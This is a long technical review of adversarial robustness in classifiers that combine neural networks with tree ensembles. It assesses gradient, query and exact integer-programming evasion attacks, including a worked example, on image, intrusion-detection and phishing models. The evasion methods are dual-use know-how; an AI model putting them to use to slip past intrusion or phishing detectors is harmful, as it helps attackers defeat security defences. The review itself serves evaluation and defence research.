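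They also used Square Attack to test an attacker who sees only the full system's final label. The system kept 89.2% accuracy, and they call it robust to such attackers. But this attack also ran for only ten iterations, and it was less effective than ordinary Square Attack aimed at the ResNet alone, which produced images that the system classified correctly 87.8% of the time. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a random change has helped until the label changes, so ten iterations are far too few to establish robustness.

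### Would a secret forest help?

Cohen and Giryes concede that the collapse suggests gradient masking, but reply that an attacker with full knowledge must have the forest's parameters, which a defender can change quickly. Training the forest took 71 seconds, so they suggest hiding it like a secret key and even retraining it for every classification. They recommend adding the forest to adversarial training because the forest helps against attackers who don't have full knowledge.

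Averaged PGD tests this idea directly because the attacker doesn't use the forest. Accuracy still fell to 5.5%, so hiding or replacing the forest would have made almost no difference. The attack changes the image so that the ResNet gives the wrong class high scores on most variants, and every forest trained on the ResNet's scores gets the same misleading input. A cryptographic key protects a message because a different key gives a different result, but forests trained on the same data for the same task are meant to agree.

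The reply looked somewhat stronger in 2021, when Cohen and Giryes's preprint reported 22.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under averaged PGD with the forest and 5.1% without it. That suggested a hidden forest let the classifier get about one more image in six right. The 2024 version replaces the 22.3% with 5.5%, while the figure without the forest is still 5.1%. The forest's accuracy on SVHN also fell, from 34.3% to 21.0%.

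Keeping the variants secret would matter more, since accuracy fell from 77.9% to 5.5% when the attack allowed for them. But an attacker needs to know only the kinds of change, not the particular variants of an image, and rotations, crops and colour shifts are standard tools.

Cohen and Giryes also argue that images that defeat the forest shouldn't count as adversarial examples, because people can easily spot them. Their evidence is a selection of example pictures, and they call the claim counterintuitive themselves. Their measurements don't support it. On CIFAR-10, images from the imitation attack had an average ℓ2 distance of 1.27 from the originals when the target was the forest on the ordinary ResNet, the same as for the ResNet alone. For forests on adversarially trained networks, which they consider the stronger systems, the distances were slightly larger, at 1.36 and 1.38.

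### Adversarially trained networks and a weak attack

The results look much better for forests on adversarially trained networks. Cohen and Giryes used two training methods. TRADES trains a network on altered images and penalises changes in its output within the budget. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) smooths the output around each image without using labels. The preprint also gives results for these networks with the variants but no forest:

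| System (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary PGD, 100 steps | Averaged PGD, 10 steps | Imitation attack, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES alone | 71.8% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| TRADES with variants | 72.8% | 70.4% | 74.8% |
| TRADES with variants and forest | 76.2% | 73.5% | 82.8% |
| VAT alone | 20.1% | 54.8% | 58.8% |
| VAT with variants | 79.3% | 53.2% | 57.2% |
| VAT with variants and forest | 82.4% | 54.6% | 63.6% |

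The imitation attack in the last column overstates how robust the networks are on their own. It leaves TRADES alone with 84.0% accuracy, but an attacker with full knowledge of the model can run ordinary PGD, which leaves 71.8%. That gap of about 12 points is far more than chance would explain in a sample of 250 images. For VAT alone, the imitation attack overstates accuracy by nearly 39 points. The 82.8% for TRADES with the forest therefore doesn't show that the combination is very robust, or that adding the forest slightly lowers robustness.

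Even 71.8% is probably too high. Cohen and Giryes's PGD pushed each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class. An attacker who accepts any wrong class has more ways to succeed. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced a different adversarially trained network to 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

The imitation attack did so badly against TRADES alone partly because Cohen and Giryes built it for a system with variants and a forest, and TRADES alone has neither. But it was also too weak against the combination it was built for, lowering the accuracy of TRADES with the forest only from 84.3% on clean images to 82.8%.

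The difference between 84.0% and 82.8% is three images out of 250, under an attack that barely worked on either system. The lowest scores were 71.8% for TRADES alone and 73.5% with the forest, but these come from different attacks, one of which ran ten times as long as the other. Neither comparison shows which system is more robust.

The strongest evidence for the forest is the gap between 74.8% and 82.8% for TRADES with variants, which shrinks to three points under averaged PGD. Much of the gap may reflect ordinary accuracy rather than robustness. On the undefended ResNet, the variants lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points, and the forest regained two of them. It may be recovering lost accuracy in a similar way here.

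Settling this would require running BPDA for several hundred steps with the real forest in the forward pass, and attacking TRADES alone for as many steps. Adding the forest to TRADES could make the classifier more or less robust. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that had been combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

### Forests that start earlier in the network

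Augmented Random Forest is a poor proxy for Ding and colleagues' best hybrids because its forest receives the network's scores after the attack has already changed the decision. Their forests take features from the middle of the network, before most of that distortion builds up. The drop to 8.8% is therefore strong evidence against hybrids whose forest starts at the end of the network, but much weaker evidence against hybrids like theirs.

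In their preprint, Cohen and Giryes point out that BPDA could also estimate the gradient of Ding and colleagues' hybrid, but they attacked only their own system. The attack would be simple to set up because the layers that Ding and colleagues discarded can serve as the smooth substitute for the trees. Those layers turn the same features into the same classes, and the attacker already has them.

Ding and colleagues' borrowed-gradient test came close to a BPDA attack, but their attacker stopped once the original network made a mistake. A BPDA attacker would run the forest at every step and keep going, within the budget, until the forest was wrong. If the discarded layers were a poor guide to the forest, the attacker could smooth the trees or train a closer imitation of them.

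No such test of a convolutional network with trees on top seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026, although researchers have kept building these systems and similar ones. Bhavikatti and Stamp gave a random forest 4,096 features from sixteen CNNs and report 77.7% accuracy on malware images, but no results under evasion. *Robust Industrial Cyber Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings* (2026) puts XGBoost on features from a spiking neural network, which passes signals as brief pulses, and tests it against corrupted training data. *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (2026) runs both gradient and query attacks on a CNN, but replaces its decision layer with fuzzy logic rather than trees.

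The belief that trees rule out gradient attacks also still affects how researchers test trees. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* used only transfer attacks on its random forest, on the grounds that the trees "do not give us anything to work with". Four years earlier, Castiglione and colleagues had published a way to get a gradient from a forest.

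## Whether tree ensembles are harder to evade than neural networks

A tree layer could still be worth adding if tree ensembles were themselves robust. The ensemble would then resist small changes to its features under any attack, and a hybrid might keep some of that resistance. Researchers can check robustness more thoroughly for tree ensembles than for most neural networks, because they can often compute the smallest change that makes a tree ensemble misclassify an input.

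### Computing the nearest evasion

A tree ensemble gives the same answer for every input within a cell, so the nearest adversarial example lies at the edge of the nearest cell with a wrong answer. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) expresses the search for that cell as a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. Such a program minimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1.

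The earlier three-tree example, with features z = (0.62, 0.30) and a two-to-one vote for "cat", is small enough to write out in full.

Each split gets a variable that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", where "yes" is a vote for "cat". The variable p₁ stands for "z₁ is above 0.5", p₂ for "z₁ is above 0.6" and p₃ for "z₂ is above 0.4". A number above 0.6 is also above 0.5, so the program needs the constraint p₂ ≤ p₁. Without it, the solver could choose answers that no input can produce.

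Each leaf also gets a variable, which is 1 if the input ends up in that leaf. Exactly one leaf per tree can be active, and only if every split on the path to it has the right answer. For a split inside a deeper tree, this means

(sum of the leaves on its "yes" side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of the leaves on its "no" side).

In the example, each tree has only one split, so the variables for the "cat" leaves, c₁, c₂ and c₃, equal p₁, p₂ and p₃.

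The misclassification constraint requires the ensemble to give the wrong answer, which here means at most one vote for "cat", or c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≤ 1. In general, the program multiplies each leaf's variable by the leaf's value and requires the sum of these products to fall on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

The last ingredient is distance. Keeping z₁ above 0.6 costs nothing, lowering it to 0.6 costs 0.02, and lowering it to 0.5 costs 0.12. The expression 0.12 − 0.10p₁ − 0.02p₂ gives all three costs. Raising z₂ past 0.4 costs just over 0.10, or roughly 0.10p₃. Under the ℓ∞ norm, only the larger of the two changes counts, so the program is:

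minimise b, subject to

- p₂ ≤ p₁
- c₁ = p₁, c₂ = p₂, c₃ = p₃
- c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≤ 1
- 0.12 − 0.10p₁ − 0.02p₂ ≤ b
- 0.10p₃ ≤ b
- p₁, p₂ and p₃ are each 0 or 1

Only six combinations of answers are consistent:

| z₁ above 0.5 | z₁ above 0.6 | z₂ above 0.4 | "Cat" votes | Largest change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 0 (the original picture) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | 0.10 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 0.10 |
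| Yes | No | No | 1 | 0.02 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | 0.12 |
| No | No | No | 0 | 0.12 |

Three of them make "dog" the winner, and the smallest change needed for any of the three is 0.02. The solver has therefore found an adversarial example and proved that no smaller change would work. If changes were limited to 0.01, this picture would count as certified.

Whether a tree outputs numbers or classes hardly matters for this method, because a leaf in a classification tree holds class probabilities, which are numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues ran their program on an ordinary random forest from scikit-learn. Ding and colleagues set the method aside because it handled trees that output numbers and their own trees output classes.

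### Hard in theory, often feasible in practice

Deciding whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive total is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by converting 3-SAT into trees. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". Each condition becomes a small tree. With m conditions, the path on which a tree's condition fails ends in a leaf with value −m, and all its other leaves have value 1. One failed condition makes the total negative, so the total is positive only if every condition holds. A fast way to find a positive total for any ensemble would therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

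Trees learned from data are rarely this difficult, and a small perturbation budget makes the search much easier. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that a robustness check covers only a small region around one input. Any split whose threshold lies outside that region gives the same result for every input in the region, so the solver can discard every leaf that the altered input can't reach.

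A single tree is easy even without a budget. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. (The first author is not the Chen who led the ZOO paper.) It measures the distance from the input to each leaf with a wrong answer and takes the smallest. For K trees with up to n leaves each and d features, their limit on the running time is

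min{O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ)},

which stays manageable if there are only a few trees or a few features.

Practical ensembles have many of both. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the exact program took an average of 0.012 seconds per example on a small breast-cancer dataset and 68 minutes on particle-physics data. Their faster method combines the trees in small groups and can stop early, returning a distance within which it guarantees that no adversarial example exists. On the particle-physics data, it took 1.3 seconds, and the distance it guaranteed was 79% of the exact one.

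Later methods are faster still. Veritas, a program by Devos and colleagues, explores the most promising combinations of leaves first and can report both an upper and a lower limit whenever it stops. On handwritten digits, it found the smallest possible change, and proved it was the smallest, in 99% of cases. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial examples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. Searching those features first made the attacks 7.7 times faster on average.

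Forests take longer to search than boosted trees. Cascioli and colleagues ran the exact program on 10,000 digits in 20 minutes for XGBoost, but needed 2.7 hours for a random forest. On six of their ten datasets, the forest runs hit a six-hour limit. The longer search makes a forest slower to check but doesn't show that it is robust. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also reports that search time rises steeply with the depth and number of trees. An exact search of forests as large as Ding and colleagues' would therefore probably be impractical, though a faster method might still give useful bounds.

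### How much ordinary attacks miss

Exact distances also show how far an ordinary attack falls short. Chen and colleagues compared them with the results of an attack that sees only the model's final labels. The models were boosted trees with ordinary training, and every feature ranged from 0 to 1. The distances are average ℓ∞ changes:

| Data | Distance found by the attack | Exact minimum | Ratio |
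|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 1.1 |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 1.3 |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 2.7 |
| Clothing pictures | 0.048 | 0.014 | 3.4 |
| Particle physics | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 5.4 |
| Digits, all ten | 0.070 | 0.011 | 6.4 |
| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 36 |

(For clothing, particle physics and all ten digits, the exact averages cover 50 examples instead of 500, so those ratios are approximate.)

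The attack found a distance close to the minimum on the breast-cancer data, but on web spam its distance was 36 times the minimum. Label-query attacks, such as the short Boundary Attack runs on Ding and colleagues' hybrids, can therefore make trees look far more robust than they are.

The exact distances vary widely. The breast-cancer model withstood changes almost 300 times as large as the web-spam model did, although both are boosted trees, so using trees is not enough to make a model robust. On all ten digits, the smallest change that evaded the model averaged 0.011, or about three of the 255 grey levels.

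Part of the weakness may come from jagged decision boundaries. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a similar integer program to find places where raising one feature flips a boosted ensemble's answer and raising it slightly more flips it back. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted chance of malignancy dropped sharply and then jumped up again within a tiny range of one measurement. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

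Chandra and colleagues also checked a published boosted model at 2,200 test points and found 258 cases in which a small change to the input could flip the prediction. Only 35 of these had training examples of both classes nearby, which would make a flip unsurprising. In 137, all the nearby training examples had the same label, so there was no sign in the data of a boundary between classes. The other 86 had too few neighbours to tell.

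### On digits, trees were the easiest to evade

Kantchelian and colleagues used their program to compare trees with other models on a simple task, telling handwritten 2s from 6s. They trained the models on 11,876 images, then measured the smallest change that made each model misclassify an image, using 100 test images that every model had classified correctly.

| Model | Errors on ordinary images | Search for the smallest change |
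|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two versions | 1.5% | Exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees, depth 4) | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest (80 trees, depth up to 22) | 0.20% | Exact |
| Combination of 60 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Approximate |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 0.25% | Approximate |

The two tree ensembles were about as accurate as the best models but were the easiest to evade under all four norms tested (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞). The support vector machine was apparently the hardest to evade overall. Kantchelian and colleagues show the distances only as charts, but Chen and colleagues found an exact average of 0.057 on the same two digits, or about 15 grey levels per pixel, which gives an idea of the scale.

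Gradient descent may miss the nearest adversarial example, so the neural network's true distances could be smaller than the reported ones, which would make it easier to evade than it appears. The trees' distances are exact. But the combination of linear classifiers, which works like a shallow neural network, was also searched exactly. It was clearly harder to evade than the trees, and its results were very similar to the neural network's. The gap between the network and the trees is therefore unlikely to come only from a weak attack on the network.

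The comparison is still narrow. It covers one easy two-class task, and the neural network was small, with 150 hidden units and no convolutional layers. Kantchelian and colleagues also chose each model's settings to minimise errors on the test images, without considering robustness. This may have hurt some models more than others.

They then tried to harden the boosted trees with a method they call adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, they altered every training image by changing up to 28 of its 784 pixels, choosing the changes that most worsened the current ensemble's predictions. They trained the next tree on both the original and the altered images. Over 1,000 rounds, they trained the ensemble on more than 11 million altered images. The resulting ensemble, which used trees of depth 6 instead of 4, had a slightly lower error rate on ordinary images, 0.20%.

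The hardened trees went from among the most brittle models to the most robust when Kantchelian and colleagues measured changes by the number of pixels altered (the ℓ0 norm), the kind of change the trees had been trained on. Under the other three norms, the trees were even easier to evade than before hardening.

The exact solver had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues used the best example it found within an hour. A longer search could only find smaller changes, so the ℓ0 improvement may be overstated and the losses under the other norms may be larger than reported. Ding and colleagues' remark that adversarial training could easily deal with this attack is true for the ℓ0 norm at best.

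### On network traffic, trees were the hardest to evade

The most favourable evidence for trees comes from the intrusion-detection study mentioned earlier, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, which Abdulhamid Zaro published in November 2026. It uses a public collection of labelled network traffic, CIC-IDS2017, with many known errors corrected. Each record uses 82 measurements, such as duration and packet sizes, to describe one connection.

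Zaro trained a random forest, XGBoost, a one-dimensional CNN and a small transformer to tell attacks from normal traffic. Zaro set each model's alarm threshold so that the model flagged about 1% of normal connections, then measured how many altered attacks it still flagged.

The attacker could change 42 of the 82 measurements, roughly those that depend on what the attacker's own computer sends and when. The server's replies and various protocol fields stayed fixed. Budgets apply on a logarithmic scale, so a budget of 0.2 let the attacker roughly double a typical changeable measurement, and a budget of 0.5 let the attacker multiply it by about five.

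One of the attacks designed for the trees looked up the thresholds within each connection's permitted range and tried values just above and below them. It was meant to find small regions where the trees are wrong, which an attack that tests only the ends of the range could miss.

| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result at budgets up to 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
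| White-box PGD at 0.5 | – | – | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| Score queries (SimBA) at 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Threshold search at 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | – | – |
| Exact search at 0.5, certified detection | at least 98.8% | at least 99.3% | – | – |

The exact search, which follows Kantchelian and colleagues, makes this result convincing. It covered up to 200 connections from each of six attack types in each of five repeated runs. Across both budgets, it found only 55 successful evasions and left 49 cases undecided. The trees' high scores therefore can't come from gradient masking, because even a better attack could have found almost no evasions within the permitted changes.

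The tree ensembles' lead over the neural networks is clear at a budget of 0.5 but much smaller at 0.2. It also depends on the network, since the transformer resisted evasion far better than the CNN at 0.5. Both networks trained for only ten passes through the data, without adversarial training, and Zaro notes that stronger networks might behave differently. On a second dataset, the worst results at budgets up to 0.2 were 99.8% for the forest, 99.1% for XGBoost and 96.3% for the CNN.

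The results barely changed when Zaro repeated most of the attacks with arithmetic rules enforced, such as that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. At 0.5, SimBA still left the forest at 99.7% and the CNN at 20.7%. The repeat addresses a possible objection to the original attacks, in which between 74% and 93% of the altered records were impossible because they broke at least one of these rules.

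This robustness applies only to small changes to attacks of types in the training data. When Zaro left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on it, average detection fell to 76.2% for the forest and 40.2% for XGBoost. The networks did worse, at 25.8% and 22.8%. The drops for the tree ensembles still matter because a real attacker may well find it easier to switch methods than to disguise an old one.

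### Trees fail when every feature can change

In another November 2026 study, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) reached a very different result on CIC-IDS2017, an earlier version of the same traffic data. They attacked XGBoost on that dataset and on N-BaIoT, a collection of traffic from household devices. They trained a small neural network to imitate XGBoost's probabilities, ran a version of PGD on that network and tried the altered records on XGBoost. The attacker could change every feature.

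They also altered the records at random by up to the same amount, to see how much of the attack's success came from aiming the changes. On CIC-IDS2017, the aimed attack fooled XGBoost up to 38.5 percentage points more often than random noise did, with the largest gap at a budget of 0.3. On N-BaIoT, the largest gap was 52.0 points, at a budget of 0.1. At a budget of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 64.7% of the N-BaIoT records and noise on 26.1%.

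XGBoost is probably weaker than these figures suggest, because the attack never used its trees. Nassiri and colleagues also attacked two large neural networks for tabular data, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, which learn a new task from labelled examples supplied with each query. For TabPFN-2.5, the largest gaps between the attack and noise were 38.0 and 54.3 points, almost the same as for XGBoost, so trees showed no clear advantage in this test.

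Random forests can fail as badly as XGBoost, which did poorly under Square Attack in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. In the same paper, a random forest's accuracy on the UNSW-NB15 traffic data fell almost to zero at attack budgets above 0.167. The forest's accuracy averaged 0.184 over all budgets, while a small neural network on the same data averaged 0.692 under a white-box FGSM attack, even though the network was much less accurate on unaltered records.

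On phishing pages, the order was reversed, and the forest averaged 0.793 while the network averaged 0.610. Neither comparison is exact because the two models faced different attacks, but the network's white-box attacker had the advantage of knowing the whole model. The forest's sharp drop on UNSW-NB15 is therefore evidence against the idea that trees are generally harder to evade.

### What could explain the disagreement

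Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits may use measurements that the attacker couldn't change, but doesn't test this explanation. Repeating the exact search with the attacker also allowed to change the other 40 measurements would test it directly.

Cascioli and colleagues found that a search limited to an average of 19% of the features missed only about 6% of the adversarial examples that a full search found. This is indirect evidence that most evasions depend on a few features. If they do, fixing those features could block nearly all evasions.

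The way Nassiri and colleagues prepared their data also supports this. They removed seven measurements from CIC-IDS2017 because each alone could separate attacks from normal traffic with more than 97% accuracy. Four of them describe the server's replies, which Zaro's attacker couldn't change. Zaro's trees may have relied on this kind of information, while Nassiri's XGBoost model was trained without it.

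However, Zaro's neural networks had the same fixed measurements and still failed at a budget of 0.5, so the explanation works only if the trees relied on those measurements more than the networks did. That is plausible, since a tree can classify an input with a few splits on the most informative features. A network usually combines many features, and small changes to each can add up.

The budgets are also on different scales. Nassiri and colleagues and *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* measure changes in standard deviations of the original values, while Zaro uses standard deviations of their logarithms. Suppose 99 connections carry 1,000 bytes each and one carries a million. The standard deviation is then about 99,400 bytes, so a budget of 0.3 would let an attacker add almost 30,000 bytes to a 1,000-byte connection. On the logarithmic scale, the same budget would let the attacker add only about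 230 bytes. Traffic data often contains a few huge values like this, so Zaro's attacker may have been limited to much smaller changes even at the same nominal budget.

The definition of evasion also differs. Zaro's alarm threshold is low, so an attack evades it only by looking more normal than the most suspicious 1% of normal traffic. Nassiri and colleagues counted any change in the predicted class as a success, including cases where XGBoost began to classify normal traffic as an attack. The same trees would probably look more robust by Zaro's measure.

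The amount of training data may also matter. Zaro's models learned from about 120,000 connections in each run, while the XGBoost models in the other study learned from 2,000. More data should leave fewer accidental gaps in the boundary, though neither study tested how the amount of data affects robustness. Tree depth may matter too. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found that on larger or more complex datasets, smaller changes seemed to be enough to fool deeper trees with ordinary training. Training for robustness can have a much larger effect. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised the average exact distance for 2s and 6s from 0.057 to 0.313.

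Images lack most of the conditions that favoured Zaro's trees. An attacker can usually change every pixel, and no single pixel identifies a digit as reliably as a server's reply can identify an attack. The fragile thresholds just above black, described earlier, also weaken trees on digits.

### From raw features to a network's features

All of these trees used raw pixels or hand-designed measurements, not features from a neural network. The exact program lets the attacker set each feature directly and, apart from any added rules, independently of the others, but the attacker of a hybrid can set only the pixels.

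That could make the forest either easier or harder to evade. In the three-tree example, the nearest evasion lowers z₁ by 0.02 and leaves z₂ unchanged. A change to a few pixels might lower z₁ by ten times as much if the network amplifies it. But it might be impossible to lower z₁ without raising z₂ past 0.4, which would restore a vote for "cat". The 0.02 is the exact minimum change to the trees' inputs. Finding the minimum change to the picture would require a program that includes the feature extractor as well as the forest, and none of these studies attempted one.

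## Whether robustness comes from the features or from the decision layer

A hybrid is harder to evade when changes to the pixels can move the features only a little, and when the features must move far before the trees' prediction changes. A short calculation separates the extractor's contribution from the trees'.

### A bound with two parts

Let F(x) be the features of image x, and suppose that no change to the image moves them by more than L times its own size:

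‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖.

Suppose that a change of size d to the input x moves the features F(x) by at most L·d, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose also that the trees give the same class to every point less than a distance r from F(x). Then any change smaller than r/L moves the features by less than r, so it cannot change the hybrid's classification.

In the three-tree example, the nearest evasion was 0.02 away in feature space, so r = 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and both distances use the ℓ∞ norm, an extractor with L = 5 guarantees that changes of less than 0.004 per pixel, or about one of the 255 grey levels, cannot evade the trees. With L = 0.5, the guarantee for the same trees extends to changes of less than 0.04, or about ten grey levels.

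This argument doesn't require trees. Suppose a linear layer answers "cat" if 2z₁ + z₂ is above 1.48. The picture in the example scores 1.54. Moving each feature by up to t lowers the score by at most 3t, so the answer can't change until t reaches 0.06/3 = 0.02. This linear layer has the same r as the three trees, so it gives the same guarantee as they do with either extractor. Replacing a linear layer with trees improves the bound only if the trees have a larger r. The bound doesn't depend on whether the decision layer has a gradient.

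A low L isn't enough on its own either. Dividing every feature by ten divides L by ten, but it also brings the classes ten times closer together, so r shrinks by the same factor. A useful extractor has to keep the features steady under attack and the classes apart.

The bound is often loose because it combines the worst case at each stage. L describes the most damaging direction for any image, which may not push the features towards a threshold that matters. Some points within r may also be unreachable by changing the pixels. The true minimum change can therefore be much larger than r/L, so a low r/L doesn't prove that a hybrid is easy to evade. Measuring how far one attack moves the features, as Ding and colleagues did, can instead overestimate robustness, because another attack might move them further.

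The features also limit how robust any decision layer can be. If permitted changes can give a cat picture and a dog picture the same features, no decision layer can be robust on both.

### Robust features under a new decision layer

The best evidence on feature extractors comes from experiments that freeze one and retrain the layers after it. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had 87.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 45.8% under PGD at a budget of 8/255. They divided it into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained them on ordinary images only. Robust accuracy rose slightly when they retrained just the final layers, but dropped suddenly as they retrained more of the network. The new final layers were trained without adversarial examples, so the robustness must have come mainly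 from the features.

They also froze extractors trained on one set of images and fitted a new linear layer for another. The budget was 5/255 for the ImageNet extractors and 8/255 for the others:

| Extractor's training data → new task | Extractor's training | Ordinary accuracy | Under PGD | Under Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 83.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 72.1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
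| Half of CIFAR-100 → same half | Ordinary | 80.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → same half | Adversarial | 65.0% | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → other half | Ordinary | 71.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → other half | Adversarial | 58.5% | 15.9% | 15.3% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 88.3% | 22.7% | 26.0% |

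With ordinary features, the new classifier had no robustness in any of these tests. With adversarially trained features, it kept some robustness, but much less on a new task than on the old one. When Shafahi and colleagues adversarially trained the same type of network directly on CIFAR-10, it reached 53.1% accuracy under PGD at 5/255, compared with 22.7% for the classifier on transferred features. Hybrids are usually used on the task their feature extractor was trained for, which is the more favourable case.

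Freezing the extractor matters for robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, with almost no penalty for changing its original features, ordinary accuracy reached 89.1% but accuracy under PGD fell to 0.6%. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 79.4% and 17.6%. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, reports that robust features also make models more robust after fine-tuning, but the CIFAR results suggest that this benefit depends on how much fine-tuning changes the features.

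In another experiment, which is close to a hybrid, Shafahi and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a small neural network of up to five hidden layers. On ordinary ImageNet features, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.00% with no hidden layers to 0.31% with three and 6.61% with five. They suspected that the loss had become too flat for PGD to follow, so they switched to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which avoids that problem. Accuracy fell to 0.00%, which showed that the extra layers had added only gradient masking. On adversarially trained features, the classifiers stayed robust under this attack however many layers they had. The experiment didn't include a forest, which might behave differently.

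However, robust features don't guarantee a robust classifier. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) also froze adversarially trained extractors and retrained only the linear layer on ordinary images. Ordinary accuracy improved, but robustness fell by more. The extractor hadn't changed, so L hadn't either. The paper's explanation is that robustness depends on which combinations of features the classifier selects. Ordinary trees could also select poor combinations, because their training algorithm picks whichever splits best separate unaltered examples. The attacks on the forest that Cohen and Giryes put on a TRADES network were too weak to show whether this happened.

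### Four models on the same features

Another way to isolate the decision layer is to give several models identical features. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, did this with four models and 30 website features, each marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker changes the features directly and incurs a penalty for each change. The penalty is at most 2 for making a surface feature, such as the site's certificate, look fully legitimate, and up to 8 for the domain's age. An exact search found the evasion with the lowest total penalty for each of 300 phishing sites that all four models had caught.

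| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Median evasion cost | Middle half of costs | No evasion found, restricted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 1–2 | 0% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 2–3 | 18% |
| Standard gradient boosting | 95.3% | 2 | 2–2 | 17% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 2–3 | 19% |

The trees were more accurate than logistic regression, but their median evasion cost was the same. Attackers also changed much the same features against every model, with three features accounting for between 82% and 96% of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions.

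Most costs are 1, 2 or 3, so the median can hide small differences between classifiers. The middle half of the costs suggests that the random forest and XGBoost were slightly harder to evade. Allagan and colleagues also prove that if a given share of detected sites can evade the classifier with one change at the lowest price, then at least that share has an evasion cost no higher than that price. They conclude that no classifier can do better unless the features or prices change. The proof doesn't show this, because the share depends on the classifier. For example, nobody could evade a detector that called every site phishing, though it would be useless. Their measurements do show that the four models they tested share a weakness.

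The last column comes from a test with only eight features, most of them hard to change. Attackers also couldn't make the infrastructure features, such as the domain's age, look fully legitimate. Within its budget of 18, the search failed to evade tree ensembles for 17% to 19% of sites, but it evaded logistic regression every time. The choice of model began to matter once the features ruled out some of the easy ways to evade detection.

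Trees had a much larger advantage over neural networks in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, where every model also received the same measurements. They kept that advantage when the models were trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic. At budgets up to 0.2, the lowest detection rates were 98.5% for the random forest, 98.2% for XGBoost and 80.3% for the CNN. But a CNN computes its own features from the measurements, so its weakness could come from those features instead of its decision layer.

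### Trees trained to resist changes

Ordinary tree training ignores how close the examples are to a threshold. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points and two features. Ordinary training picks a split on one feature that gets eight points right, even though all ten are so close to the threshold that an attacker could make every answer wrong. A split on the other feature gets only seven right, but it still gets seven right after any permitted change.

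Their method scores each split by its worst case. For a split on feature j at threshold η, the robust score is

RS(j, η) = min S(j, η, I′),

where S is the usual score and I′ ranges over every permitted alteration of the training examples. Only examples within the budget of the threshold can change sides. If there are m of them, they can be arranged in up to 2ᵐ ways, which is usually too many to check. For boosted trees, the method therefore tries just four arrangements, in which these examples stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all swap sides. It takes the lowest of the four scores and chooses the split for which that score is highest.

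On MNIST, robust and ordinary boosted trees were both 98.0% accurate, but the average ℓ∞ change needed to fool them was 0.373 for the robust trees and 0.072 for the ordinary ones. These distances come from a label-query attack and may be too large, but the exact distances for 2s and 6s given earlier show a similar gain. The gain was smaller on other data. On a set of RNA measurements, robust training raised the exact distance from 0.034 to 0.054 and lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 88.0%.

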